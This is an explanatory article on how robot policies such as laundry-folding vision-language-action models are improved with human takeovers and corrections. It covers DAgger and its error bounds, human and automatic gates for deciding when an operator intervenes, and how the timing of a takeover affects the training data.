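# Learning from human interventions and corrections during robot deployment

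## Why robots need corrections to their own mistakes

Many robots now run on a learned policy, a function that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions) to the actions it takes. Engineers usually train the policy first on recordings of people doing the task. A robot working on its own then gets into situations the recordings never covered, and a person watching can take control or adjust its motion. Learning from interventions means recording those moments and retraining the policy on them. The underlying theory dates from around 2010, and by 2026 research groups were applying the method to large policies that fold laundry.

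*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these folding robots, a two-armed machine at the appliance maker Midea. A garment starts crumpled in a basket beside a table, and the robot has five minutes to pick it up, spread it out and fold it. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. The policy predicts a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy predicts again. In the laundry task of *ALOE* (2026), which also trains a VLA, each chunk holds 50 actions, and the robot executes 5 of them before the next prediction.

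Su and colleagues first trained their policy by behavior cloning, which is supervised training to copy recorded human actions. They used about 5,000 hours of varied two-armed demonstrations, followed by demonstrations of folding. They then let the robot try by itself. Each recorded attempt in which the policy is in control for all or part of the time is called a rollout. A slightly poor grasp or a crooked edge does little harm at first, but over a long fold such errors accumulate until the cloth lies in a shape that the demonstrations did not contain. The operator then makes an intervention, which is any human input that changes what the robot does during a rollout. In this system the intervention is a takeover, in which the operator's commands entirely replace the policy's until the cloth is back in a workable state. The policy then resumes. The team adds the operator's actions and the matching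 camera images to the training data, continues training with the same objective, and runs the robot again.

The finished policy succeeded in 92.5% of 80 real trials with shirts, skirts, pants and towels. π0, an earlier VLA that the team fine-tuned on the same tasks, succeeded in 76.3%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections, because the two policies also differ in architecture and pretraining, and Su and colleagues report no version of their policy without corrections.

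### Compounding error

The drift that the operator steps in to stop is an example of compounding error. A cloned policy learns from the states an expert visited, and in most of those the task is going well. A skilled person rarely lets a sleeve bunch up under the shirt, for example, so the demonstrations contain few examples of getting it out. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what it observes next. A small mistake moves the robot into a state slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake that takes it even further from that data.

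*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a policy's mistakes can add to the cost of a task. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step. For behavior cloning, ε is measured on the states that the expert visits, and the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εT². This is because the chance of a mistake somewhere in T steps is at most εT. After a mistake, the policy is off the expert's path, where a low training error guarantees nothing, and each of the remaining steps (at most T) may cost 1.

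Now suppose the policy has error ε on the states it visits itself. Its extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Ross and colleagues prove this by starting with the expert in control throughout and handing over to the policy one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a wrong action at that step.

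With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the bound for behavior cloning is 0.001 × 200² = 40, and the bound for a policy that is accurate on its own states is 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1. The maximum loss over the whole task is 200, so a cloned policy that picks the right action 999 times in 1,000 could still incur a fifth of the maximum loss.

These are upper bounds, and a given robot may do much better than either, but quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output feeds into the next. Its formula gives about 18 mistakes at these values of T and ε, compared with an expected 0.2 if errors did not spread.

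The comparison of 40 with 1 also somewhat overstates the advantage of interaction, because ε stands for a different error rate in each bound. An error rate of 0.1% is easier to reach on tidy demonstrations than on the odd states a policy drifts into, and if the rate on those states were 4%, the two bounds would be equal. The advantage also depends on u, which stays small when the expert can get back to normal within a few steps. A robot that has dropped a glass cannot recover at all, and in the worst case u is of order T and the advantage disappears.

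### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), for training a policy to be accurate on its own states:

1. Train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add the labeled states to all the data so far.
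5. Retrain on the whole set and go back to step 2.

The final policy is the one that does best in validation. Over the rounds, the training data come to include the situations that the policy's own behavior leads to, along with the right response to each. The expert may also take control for a shrinking fraction of the steps, so that poor early policies do not fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach. In the simplest version, which often worked best, the policy has full control after the first round and the expert only labels the correct actions.

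For DAgger, the bound is uTε plus a constant that the worked example leaves out, and the theory requires on the order of uT rounds, or about a thousand in that example. Ross and colleagues needed far fewer in their tests, which are now dated and used simple linear controllers in video games. In a kart-racing game, a controller trained on a human's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps did not help because they were all alike and didn't show how to recover. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned controller never learned what to do when it was right up against one and got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help in that game either.

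### From labels to interventions

Step 3 is the difficult one for people. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Learning from Interventions*, using the example of a rally car. A driver who supplies steering labels while the policy drives has no influence on where the car goes. Without feedback from their own steering, people respond late and then over-correct, so their labels are worse than their real driving. Many of the labels are also wasted on states that neither the expert nor a good policy would reach. Labeling every state is mentally demanding as well, and letting a bad policy keep driving while someone labels its mistakes can be unsafe.

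According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constantly switching between human and policy control from one step to the next makes the system oscillate, and experts then struggle to give any corrective input.

Labeling would be even harder for a VLA. In the laundry task of *ALOE*, each action consists of 14 numbers and each chunk contains 50 actions, so a complete label for one state would be 700 numbers. In practice, a person can produce those only by moving the robot's arms.

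Researchers therefore turned to interventions. HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant of DAgger in which the human decides when to take over, set the pattern that Su and colleagues follow. The operator watches, takes control when the robot gets into trouble, brings it back to a good state and returns control. The operator can now see the effects of the commands, and gives them in continuous stretches at moments of the operator's choosing. Spencer and colleagues compare this to supervising an apprentice. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, also learns from the times when the driver does not step in.

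The DAgger bound assumes a label for every state the policy visits, but a takeover supplies labels only from the moment the operator steps in. The policy-controlled steps just before the takeover, called the pre-intervention segment, often contain the actual mistake, and nobody has recorded what the robot should have done there. Once the operator takes over, the operator's actions also determine which states the robot visits, whereas the bound concerns states the policy reaches. The theory behind DAgger therefore motivates learning from takeovers but doesn't guarantee that it works.

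### When behavior cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interaction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this argument is weaker than it looked. The older analysis only counted wrong actions, while the paper analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. With probability 1 − δ, the cloned policy's shortfall is then at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward an episode can bring, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The number of steps, T, does not appear in this bound. If every step can bring a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

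The proof works with whole episodes. Until the policy and a deterministic expert first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree at some point in the episode is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof therefore does not have to account for drift separately. This is consistent with the result of Ross and colleagues, who take the per-step error as given and ask how much damage it can do, whereas Foster and colleagues start from the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also prove that under the same conditions no interactive method can improve on cloning across all problems.

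That result requires a policy class that contains the expert, a policy that shares its parameters across time steps (as ordinary neural networks do), and a deterministic expert. If the expert's choices are random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², although interaction does not generally prevent this growth either. Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with T for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, but their experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the learner, so the policy class was guaranteed to contain the expert.

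A person teaching a robot to fold shirts meets the conditions poorly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) that a human demonstrator may have more sensory input than the robot. If the demonstrator responds to something the cameras do not capture, no policy using those cameras can copy the response exactly. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the error left by this kind of mismatch can again scale with the length of the task, at least when the mismatch is measured per step.

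Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but the repair at the second step is easy. A learner that has only demonstrations must master the first move, while one trained with DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair. The example is somewhat contrived, as they acknowledge, but it illustrates a plausible reason to collect corrections: recovering from a bad grasp may be much easier to learn than never making one.

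Sriraman and colleagues also consider an expert who makes occasional errors. Once the share of corrupted actions exceeds roughly one in T (one in 200 in the example above), the number of demonstrations a learner needs to match the expert without those errors grows exponentially with T. If the learner can ask the same imperfect expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, that number grows only polynomially. This is a strong argument for interaction on long tasks. However, their experiments test language models on arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, and their learner gets a label at every state it visits.

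Robot actions raise a further difficulty because they are continuous. A policy can get a joint angle nearly right but hardly ever exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the policy then cannot achieve the kind of closeness to the expert that Foster and colleagues rely on. If the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, its error in execution can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with T, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. In unstable systems, no method that learns from expert trajectories alone can avoid this exponential growth.

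Simchowitz and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid exponential error growth in stable systems without corrections: action chunks, diffusion policies (which generate actions by removing noise from random samples), and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why chunks help, which is that a robot that executes more actions per prediction makes fewer decisions in which errors can compound. Current VLAs already use chunks, and many generate them by a denoising process, so the exponential result is a weaker argument for correcting them than it first appears. However, a robot that executes only 5 actions from each chunk of 50 gives up part of that protection in return for more recent observations.

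The benefit of corrections therefore needs to be measured for a given robot. *ClothDojo* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a VLA in a garment simulator. A person picked out failures from 800 rollouts per task, restored the simulator to a moment before or during each failure, and completed the task in virtual reality. Adding 201 of these corrections to 890 demonstrations raised the success rate for flattening garments from 69.6% to 76.5%. For folding, adding 213 corrections to 537 demonstrations raised it from 60.5% to 70.0%. Each success rate was measured over 800 test rollouts, and the gains were about as large on garments absent from the human data. However, the study did not test the effect of adding 200 more ordinary demonstrations instead.

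*RaC* (2025) comes closer to that comparison, and does so on real hardware. In three two-armed tasks, including hanging up a shirt, policies trained with human recoveries and corrections succeeded more often than policies trained on full demonstrations, and needed less data.

### The correction loop

Every system of this kind repeats the same cycle. The robot runs its current policy, and a gate triggers an intervention. The gate is the rule or person that decides when control passes between the policy and the operator. The operator's input then replaces the policy's actions or adjusts them. The team chooses which parts of the recording to keep and how heavily to weight them, then updates the policy. The new version needs a test before it goes back on a robot. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) places this test between training and release.

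## Who decides when the operator takes over

When interventions are full takeovers, the gate works as a switch. Write π(o_t) for the action that the policy chooses at time step t from the observation o_t, and h_t for the operator's action. The robot executes

a_t = g_t · h_t + (1 − g_t) · π(o_t),

where g_t is 1 while the operator is in control and 0 while the policy is. With a human gate, a person watches the robot and sets g_t. With a robot gate, software computes a score from the robot's observations and planned actions, and calls the operator when the score crosses a threshold.

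The gate also determines what the policy learns next. Su and colleagues, for example, add only the steps with g_t = 1 to their laundry robot's training data. If a gate never triggers on a certain kind of mistake, the data contains no correction for it.

### Human gates

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced the human-gated version of DAgger and tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The first policy came from behavior cloning on 10,000 expert actions. Later rounds follow DAgger, except that the system records the expert's actions only while the expert is in control. When the expert judges that the car has left the set of safe states, the expert takes over by turning the steering wheel, steers back to a safe state and presses a button to return control. In the formula, g_t = 1 whenever the state is outside this set, and nobody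 has to define the set explicitly.

Kelly and colleagues ran five rounds, each with up to 2,000 new expert actions. They then tested the resulting policy on a real car with simulated obstacles, and it had no collisions and never left the road. The policy from ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to rank the methods. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the policy's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels got worse because the car no longer responded properly to the driver's steering.

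HG-DAgger also learns a warning threshold from the takeovers. Its policy is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same task, and the spread of their outputs serves as a measure of doubt:

d(o_t) = ‖diag(C_t)‖₂,

where C_t is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. Doubt tends to be high where the training data are sparse. The system logs the doubt each time the expert takes control, and the threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the late takeovers involve policies most like the final one. In simulation, the final policy had 12 times fewer collisions per meter when it started in a state with doubt below τ than when it started above it.

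Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy and left its use in an automatic gate to future work. Such a gate would trigger less readily than the driver did. Because τ is an average of the doubt recorded at driver takeovers, some of those takeovers must have happened at doubt below τ, when the gate would not have triggered.

These results are dated, and the policy's input was just seven numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance to each lane edge, but VLA training in 2026 uses the same gate almost unchanged. At Midea, the operator takes over when the folding robot enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal state. The last criterion leaves a lot to judgment, so two operators may disagree about when a crooked fold is bad enough to correct.

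Su and colleagues collected corrections for shirts first, then skirts, pants and towels. The demonstrations and corrections together include 21.9 hours of shirt folding but only 3.0 hours of towel folding. They say later garments needed less data because the policy carried over skills from earlier ones, although a towel is also a simpler shape than a shirt. They also suggest using the falling frequency of takeovers to decide when to stop collecting data. This works only if the operator's standard for taking over stays the same, because an operator who has got used to the robot's habits may step in less often even if the policy has not improved.

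The main drawback of a human gate is that somebody has to watch the robot the whole time. Kelly and colleagues add that the method does not suit tasks where the expert cannot recognize danger and react to it quickly.

### Signals for a robot gate

**Predicted disagreement.** Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which hands over control when the policy is likely to act differently from the expert. The disagreement is

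D_t = ‖π(o_t) − h_t‖².

While the policy is driving, the expert's action h_t is unknown, so a classifier predicts from the camera image whether D_t exceeds a threshold τ. If it predicts D_t > τ, then g_t = 1; otherwise, g_t = 0. Zhang and Cho chose τ so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe.

In a racing simulator, a cloned policy that drove poorly alone drove perfectly with this gate, which gave the expert control 7% of the time on an empty track and 11% in traffic. However, the expert was a program that knew the exact positions of all the cars and could take over instantly for a single step. A person needs some warning before taking over. Zhang and Cho also trained the classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead and report a similar trend.

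**Separate thresholds for entering and leaving.** SafeDAgger ends a takeover with the same prediction that starts it. When the prediction hovers around the threshold, control passes back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, changed the rule for leaving:

- Enter operator control if the classifier predicts D_t > τ_in.
- Leave it if the actual D_t < τ_out, where τ_out < τ_in.

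During a takeover, the operator supplies an action h_t at every step, so the system can calculate the actual disagreement between the operator and the policy. The operator stays in control until this disagreement falls below the lower exit threshold, that is, until the policy's proposed actions closely match the operator's own.

This is meant to save the operator's time. LazyDAgger measures the operator's burden as L × (number of switches) + (number of operator actions), where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. Each takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the totals are 220 and 60.

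Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The policy did not learn during this test, so the results only measure how well it performed with help. The robot completed none of 10 trials alone, 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's rule and 8 of 10 with LazyDAgger's. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, but the operator performed 43 actions rather than 34. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the classifier missed a large disagreement, so the operator did not take over.

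**Novelty and risk.** Even a perfect prediction of disagreement can be a poor guide to danger. A gripper moving through open space can take many different paths safely, but a much smaller deviation can ruin a grasp. The same group therefore replaced the entry signal. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, trigger a takeover when the state is unfamiliar or when the policy is likely to fail from it:

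- Enter if N(s_t) > δ_in or R(s_t) > β_in.
- Leave if D_t < δ_out and R(s_t) < β_out, where β_out < β_in.

Novelty N is the variance of an ensemble's proposed actions, averaged over the components of the action. Risk R is 1 − Q, where Q is a learned value function that estimates the probability that the policy will reach the goal, with a discount for taking longer. The risk term covers familiar states where a small error can cause failure, such as a ring just above the peg it has to fit over. If Q is too optimistic in such a state, the robot carries on and fails. Q is also unreliable in unfamiliar states, but there the novelty term triggers the takeover regardless of Q.

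The user sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the gate should switch control to the operator. The two entry thresholds are the (1 − α) quantiles of novelty and risk over the states the policy has already visited. Because each threshold uses the full budget, the two signals together can trigger switches at up to twice the budgeted rate. In a simulated peg task with α = 1%, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

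After training on that task, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion lowered ThriftyDAgger's score to 49. But its operator performed 44 actions per successful training episode and HG-DAgger's performed 20, so the better result may partly reflect more human data. On a surgical robot routing a cable, where the two methods used similar amounts of human data, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

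Ensembles are a poor fit for policies that can produce several good answers. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, two networks may choose opposite sides, and the gate that decides when to call the operator would treat this harmless disagreement as uncertainty. Diff-DAgger, a method for diffusion policies, instead uses the policy's own training loss, which measures how well the policy removes noise added to recorded actions. During a rollout, the gate adds noise to the action the policy has just proposed, measures how well the policy removes it, and averages the error over several noise samples. It calls the operator when this average, ℓ(o_t, a_t), exceeds a high quantile of the same error on the training data. A low error shows only that the action resembles the training data for similar observations. If the cameras do not capture what has gone wrong, such as an object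 slipping inside the gripper, the error can stay low while the task fails.

### A gate calibrated for action chunks

A policy that predicts action chunks can keep producing smooth, plausible motions after it has missed a grasp. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, check each chunk against similar moments in the data that trained the policy. Their robot has two arms and three cameras, and its policy predicts 100 actions at a time. The memory stores, for every usable time step in the training data, the encoded camera images and the next 40 recorded actions. Each check has four steps:

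1. Find the 16 stored moments whose images are most similar to the current ones. The camera with the poorest match determines the similarity, so a good match in one view cannot hide a mismatch in another.
2. For each arm, compare the first 40 actions of the new chunk with the actions stored for those moments, and keep the three closest matches.
3. Take the arm with the poorer match. Its average distance from the stored actions, smoothed over up to five recent checks, is the action risk r. The average image similarity of the same three moments is the visual support s.
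4. Pass the chunk if s ≥ θ_s and r ≤ θ_r.

The operator gets control after two failed checks in a row. The policy keeps predicting in the background during the takeover and regains control after two passed checks in a row.

The search covers the whole memory while the operator is in control, because the operator may have moved the task to any stage. While the policy is in control, the search covers only short stretches of 16 training trajectories, and these stretches can only move forward. This restriction avoids matching the scene to a similar-looking moment from another stage. It also detects when the robot keeps repeating a failed grasp, because the stretches eventually reach the end of their trajectories and the check then fails automatically. In a test with a lowered object that the robot could not grasp, the gate triggered on every failure with the moving stretches and on only 30% without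 them.

The thresholds come from six expert demonstrations that Tang and Zhi kept out of training. The system runs the policy's predictions on these demonstrations, collects the scores, and sets

θ_s = the α quantile of s, and θ_r = the (1 − α) quantile of r.

While the policy is in control, α is 5%, so only scores as bad as the worst 5% from good demonstrations fail the check. When the system decides whether to return control to the policy, α is 30%. This stricter check prevents rapid switching, as in LazyDAgger. The system recomputes the thresholds after each round of training because a new policy produces different scores.

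Tang and Zhi compared this gate with an operator who decided when to make both switches. Each of seven tasks started with 30 demonstrations, and each gate then had two rounds of corrections, with five successful rollouts per round. Another policy got ten more full demonstrations instead of corrections. The table gives success over 25 rollouts without help and the extra time a person spent controlling the robot.

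| Task | First policy | More demonstrations | Manual gate | AutoIntervene | Extra human control in seconds (demonstrations / manual / AutoIntervene) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg disassembly | 16% | 60% | 56% | 72% | 679 / 287 / 127 |
| Potato transfer | 44% | 64% | 80% | 76% | 179 / 74 / 50 |
| Towel folding | 56% | 68% | 100% | 96% | 334 / 145 / 140 |
| Towel bagging | 24% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 776 / 267 / 171 |
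| Lidded box packing | 8% | 60% | 92% | 100% | 450 / 247 / 130 |
| Plant sorting | 24% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 243 / 157 / 129 |
| Towel box packing | 44% | 68% | 60% | 84% | 598 / 83 / 112 |
| Average | 30.9% | 56.0% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 466 / 180 / 123 |

On average, the automatic gate needed 74% less extra control time than the full demonstrations and 32% less than the manual gate. Both gates used the same training procedure and the same number of successful rollouts, so this is a fairly direct comparison of switching rules. The manual gate did better on two tasks, each by one rollout out of 25.

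Tang and Zhi think the manual gate did worse because people return control late. The recording then continues into states the policy already handles, so a smaller share of it shows the correction. The shorter control times fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly, for example by trimming the ends of the manual takeovers. A different operator might also switch earlier or later.

The saving applies only to recorded control time, which excludes time spent waiting for the gate to trigger, resetting the scene, and on rollouts that failed and produced no training data. In this setup the operator also has to stay at the controls between takeovers, holding a pair of leader arms that move with the robot so that a correction can start immediately.

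The gate also worked on two longer tasks. Over three rounds, success rose from 28% to 88% at packing two towels and from 8% to 48% at bagging towels and a cable. Adding ten demonstrations instead gave success rates of 52% and 28%.

### Learning when to help and how

AutoIntervene decides when control should change hands but leaves the correction itself to a person. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automate most of the corrections too. Their robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for completing the task. A scheduler repeatedly chooses which of three controllers runs next: the learning policy, a controller that moves the arm back toward a successful demonstration, or a task-specific program built from scripted motions and gripper commands. It picks the available controller with the highest value,

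ω = argmax Q(x, ω),

where x describes the current scene and the recent results of each choice. The value function Q estimates future reward minus a cost for using either helper and a cost for time. Choosing the learning policy again amounts to returning control.

A scheduler like this could come to favor the helpers and miss improvements in the policy. The system therefore runs the policy alone at regular intervals. These periods get longer if the policy makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it.

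Policies trained with UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.7% of test episodes across five tasks on a real robot arm, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator corrects the robot during reinforcement learning. The difference in human effort was larger. People controlled 0.8% of training steps with UniIntervene++ and 54% with HIL-SERL. While the robot was learning to transfer a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%.

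Scripted helper programs and people together controlled 56% of training steps, and most of the help came from the programs. When Lin and colleagues removed the helper program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked. The method thus replaces much of the operator's work with programming a helper for each task. Writing a program that reopens the gripper and retries a grasp may be practical for a ring, but is much harder for a crumpled shirt. People could also still take over for safety, so someone had to supervise the robot.

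### Attention, missed failures and needless interruptions

The clearest evidence on attention comes from a 2021 study by Hoque and colleagues, in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the peg task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did nothing else. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants also reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger.

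An automatic gate does not guarantee this advantage. With SafeDAgger, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks and the participants had to step in 22 times, compared with 8 times for ThriftyDAgger. An operator who is busy elsewhere also needs a robot that can wait safely. A robot folding cloth can usually stop with the cloth in its grippers, but a car in traffic cannot simply stop and wait. For robots that can wait, watching every one soon becomes impractical as the fleet grows, and systems such as Sirius-Fleet and ARMADA detect failures automatically.

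A person can miss a failure by looking away or reacting too slowly, but can also notice problems that no score was designed to measure. Robot gates miss failures more systematically. Tang and Zhi tested several gates on a robot opening a box, moving the box 5 cm during each attempt so that the grasp failed. AutoIntervene triggered in time in all 10 rollouts. Without its visual score, it missed every failure because the planned actions still looked normal. LazyDAgger was designed for policies that choose one action at a time, and Tang and Zhi's adaptation of it caught 40% of the failures. It then never returned control, because the policy and the operator kept disagreeing throughout the recovery.

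Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more episodes that are going well, and even a small error rate adds up over many checks. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm on 1% of its checks and runs twice a second for 60 seconds. If the 120 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The detector would interrupt about 70% of the episodes that would have succeeded without help. If 90 of every 100 episodes would have succeeded, the operator would get about 63 needless calls and at most 10 useful ones.

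Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 70% to about 1%, again assuming independence. In practice, consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a false alarm is likely to repeat at the next check, and requiring a second alarm helps less. Because repeated false alarms fall in fewer episodes, the 70% can also be an overestimate.

AutoIntervene shows that a false-alarm rate calculated by assuming independent checks can be far from the measured rate. At least 5% of checks on good demonstrations fail its thresholds, and it checks five times a second. If those checks were independent, the gate would interrupt about half of good one-minute episodes, even though it requires two failed checks in a row. In the box test, it interrupted none of 10 undisturbed rollouts, while the adapted LazyDAgger interrupted 8. However, with only 10 rollouts, a gate that interrupts 26% of good episodes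 would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms.

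## How takeover timing and operator behavior shape the data

Takeover timing also determines where the recording of a correction starts. If the operator takes over too early, there is no way to tell whether the policy would have made a mistake, and much of the recording shows behavior the policy already had. If the operator takes over too late, the robot may be in a state it cannot recover from. If it can still recover, the recording shows only the repair, and the log does not distinguish the faulty steps before the takeover from ordinary policy control.

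Even an attentive operator takes over somewhat late. If a policy issues 50 actions per second and the operator needs 0.8 seconds to notice a visible fault, decide to act and take control, the robot executes another 50 × 0.8 = 40 policy actions in that time. The controls can add to the delay. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that triggers a takeover when the operator touches a grip. On a robot with two arms and a wheeled base, the command then takes two seconds to change completely from the policy's to the operator's.

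The effect of the 40 steps depends on the training rule. Cloning only the operator's actions leaves them out, while cloning the whole rollout trains the policy to repeat them. Ai and colleagues label the 15 frames before each takeover so that training can treat them separately, and Sirius, an earlier weighting method, gives them zero weight. At 30 frames per second, this window covers half a second. An operator who takes 0.8 seconds to react would let 24 faulty frames pass, and the first 9 would still be labeled as normal autonomous execution.

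Training a policy to copy its own steps can make it much less successful. In one simulated task in *I3L*, an arm puts two strawberries in a bowl, and the first policy succeeded in 53.2% of attempts. After four rounds of corrections, training only on demonstrations and operator-controlled steps raised this to 92.8%, while training on everything, including the policy's own steps, lowered it to 10.8%. In another task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the two methods had similar success rates of 90.0% and 88.0%, respectively. The fridge task used a pretrained VLA and the strawberry task a much smaller policy, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment also doesn't separate the steps just before a takeover from the policy's other steps, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from late takeovers.

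### The effect of timing on the next policy

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only the takeover time. Their simulated robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and place it. The policy had learned the task, but in the test the object lay in an unfamiliar pose. A scripted expert took over at one of six fixed time steps and finished the episode. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the policy on each set of recordings, using the same number of expert actions every time. The new policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

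In the recordings with early takeovers, the operator used many actions to open the drawer, which the policy could already do. Fixing the total number of expert actions somewhat favors later takeovers, because each one is shorter and more of them fit within the limit. This is a sensible way to count if the operator's time at the controls is the main constraint. The advantage of waiting would be smaller if resetting the scene took longer than the correction.

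Their gate, TimelyDAgger, tries to find the right moment automatically. A VLA has one part that interprets the images and the instruction and another that generates actions, and the gate monitors the features z_t that pass between them. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these features vary most across the demonstrations. The score measures how much of the current feature vector lies outside those directions:

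s(o_t) = ‖(I − P)(z_t − μ)‖₂,

where μ is the mean feature vector in the demonstrations and P projects onto the chosen directions. The expert takes over when the score exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the system records the highest score in each of a set of successful rollouts and takes the (1 − α) quantile of these maxima. This fixes the false-alarm rate at roughly α per episode, as long as new episodes resemble the old ones, so false alarms do not add up over many checks.

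The system then adjusts τ according to what the expert does first. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last motion, the takeover probably came too late. If there is no such reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, it probably came too early. The threshold for the next episode is

τ_new = τ · exp(−βy),

where y is 1 after a late takeover, −1 after an early one and 0 if neither sign appears. With β = 0.1, for example, each late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10%. Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed threshold on two tasks, and it led to a better policy on both.

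Across 15 combinations of task and VLA in simulation, the policies trained with TimelyDAgger succeeded in 70% of attempts on average. With the same number of expert actions, the average was 52% for Diff-DAgger, 49% for full demonstrations and 47% for a "human-gated" baseline. No humans took part in the experiment. A rule that reacts to a predefined failure stood in for the human gate, so the 47% reflects the effect of late takeovers and is weak evidence of how attentive people would do. The experiment also assumes that the scripted expert can finish the task from wherever it takes over, so it excludes cases where a late takeover makes the task impossible to finish.

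On a real robot that plugs in a cable, TimelyDAgger again did best, this time followed by the human gate and then full demonstrations. This evidence is weaker because Zhao and colleagues selected the sequences of 30 consecutive trials used for each method.

One proposed way to judge takeover timing without retraining is to measure the share of the expert's recorded actions that both show the part of the task the policy cannot yet do and stay close to a good reference trajectory. In one cube-stacking task, this share was 88% for TimelyDAgger and 24% for the late baseline, and the success rates were 81% and 29%, respectively. Someone has to mark the relevant part of the task by hand, which is easy when researchers have changed exactly one thing about the scene but much harder when a deployed robot fails for unknown reasons.

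### Learning from late takeovers

With a human gate there is no threshold to adjust, and the delay changes with the operator's attention. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, therefore build the delay into the learning method. They suppose that the operator keeps a running total of how bad the policy's recent actions have been, and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance κ:

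c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > κ,

where c is the cost the operator assigns to an action in a given state, and w is how many steps back the operator considers. An attentive operator has a low κ. One who is distracted, or who has come to trust the policy, has a higher κ and takes over later, although a severe error can exceed any tolerance at once.

Takeovers give partial information about the cost c, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the operator took over at the end of segment A with tolerance κ_A, and let segment B pass with tolerance κ_B. Then c(A) > κ_A and c(B) ≤ κ_B. If κ_A ≥ κ_B, c(A) must be greater than c(B). If κ_A < κ_B, we can't tell which segment has the higher cost, because a relaxed operator lets through mistakes that an attentive one would stop.

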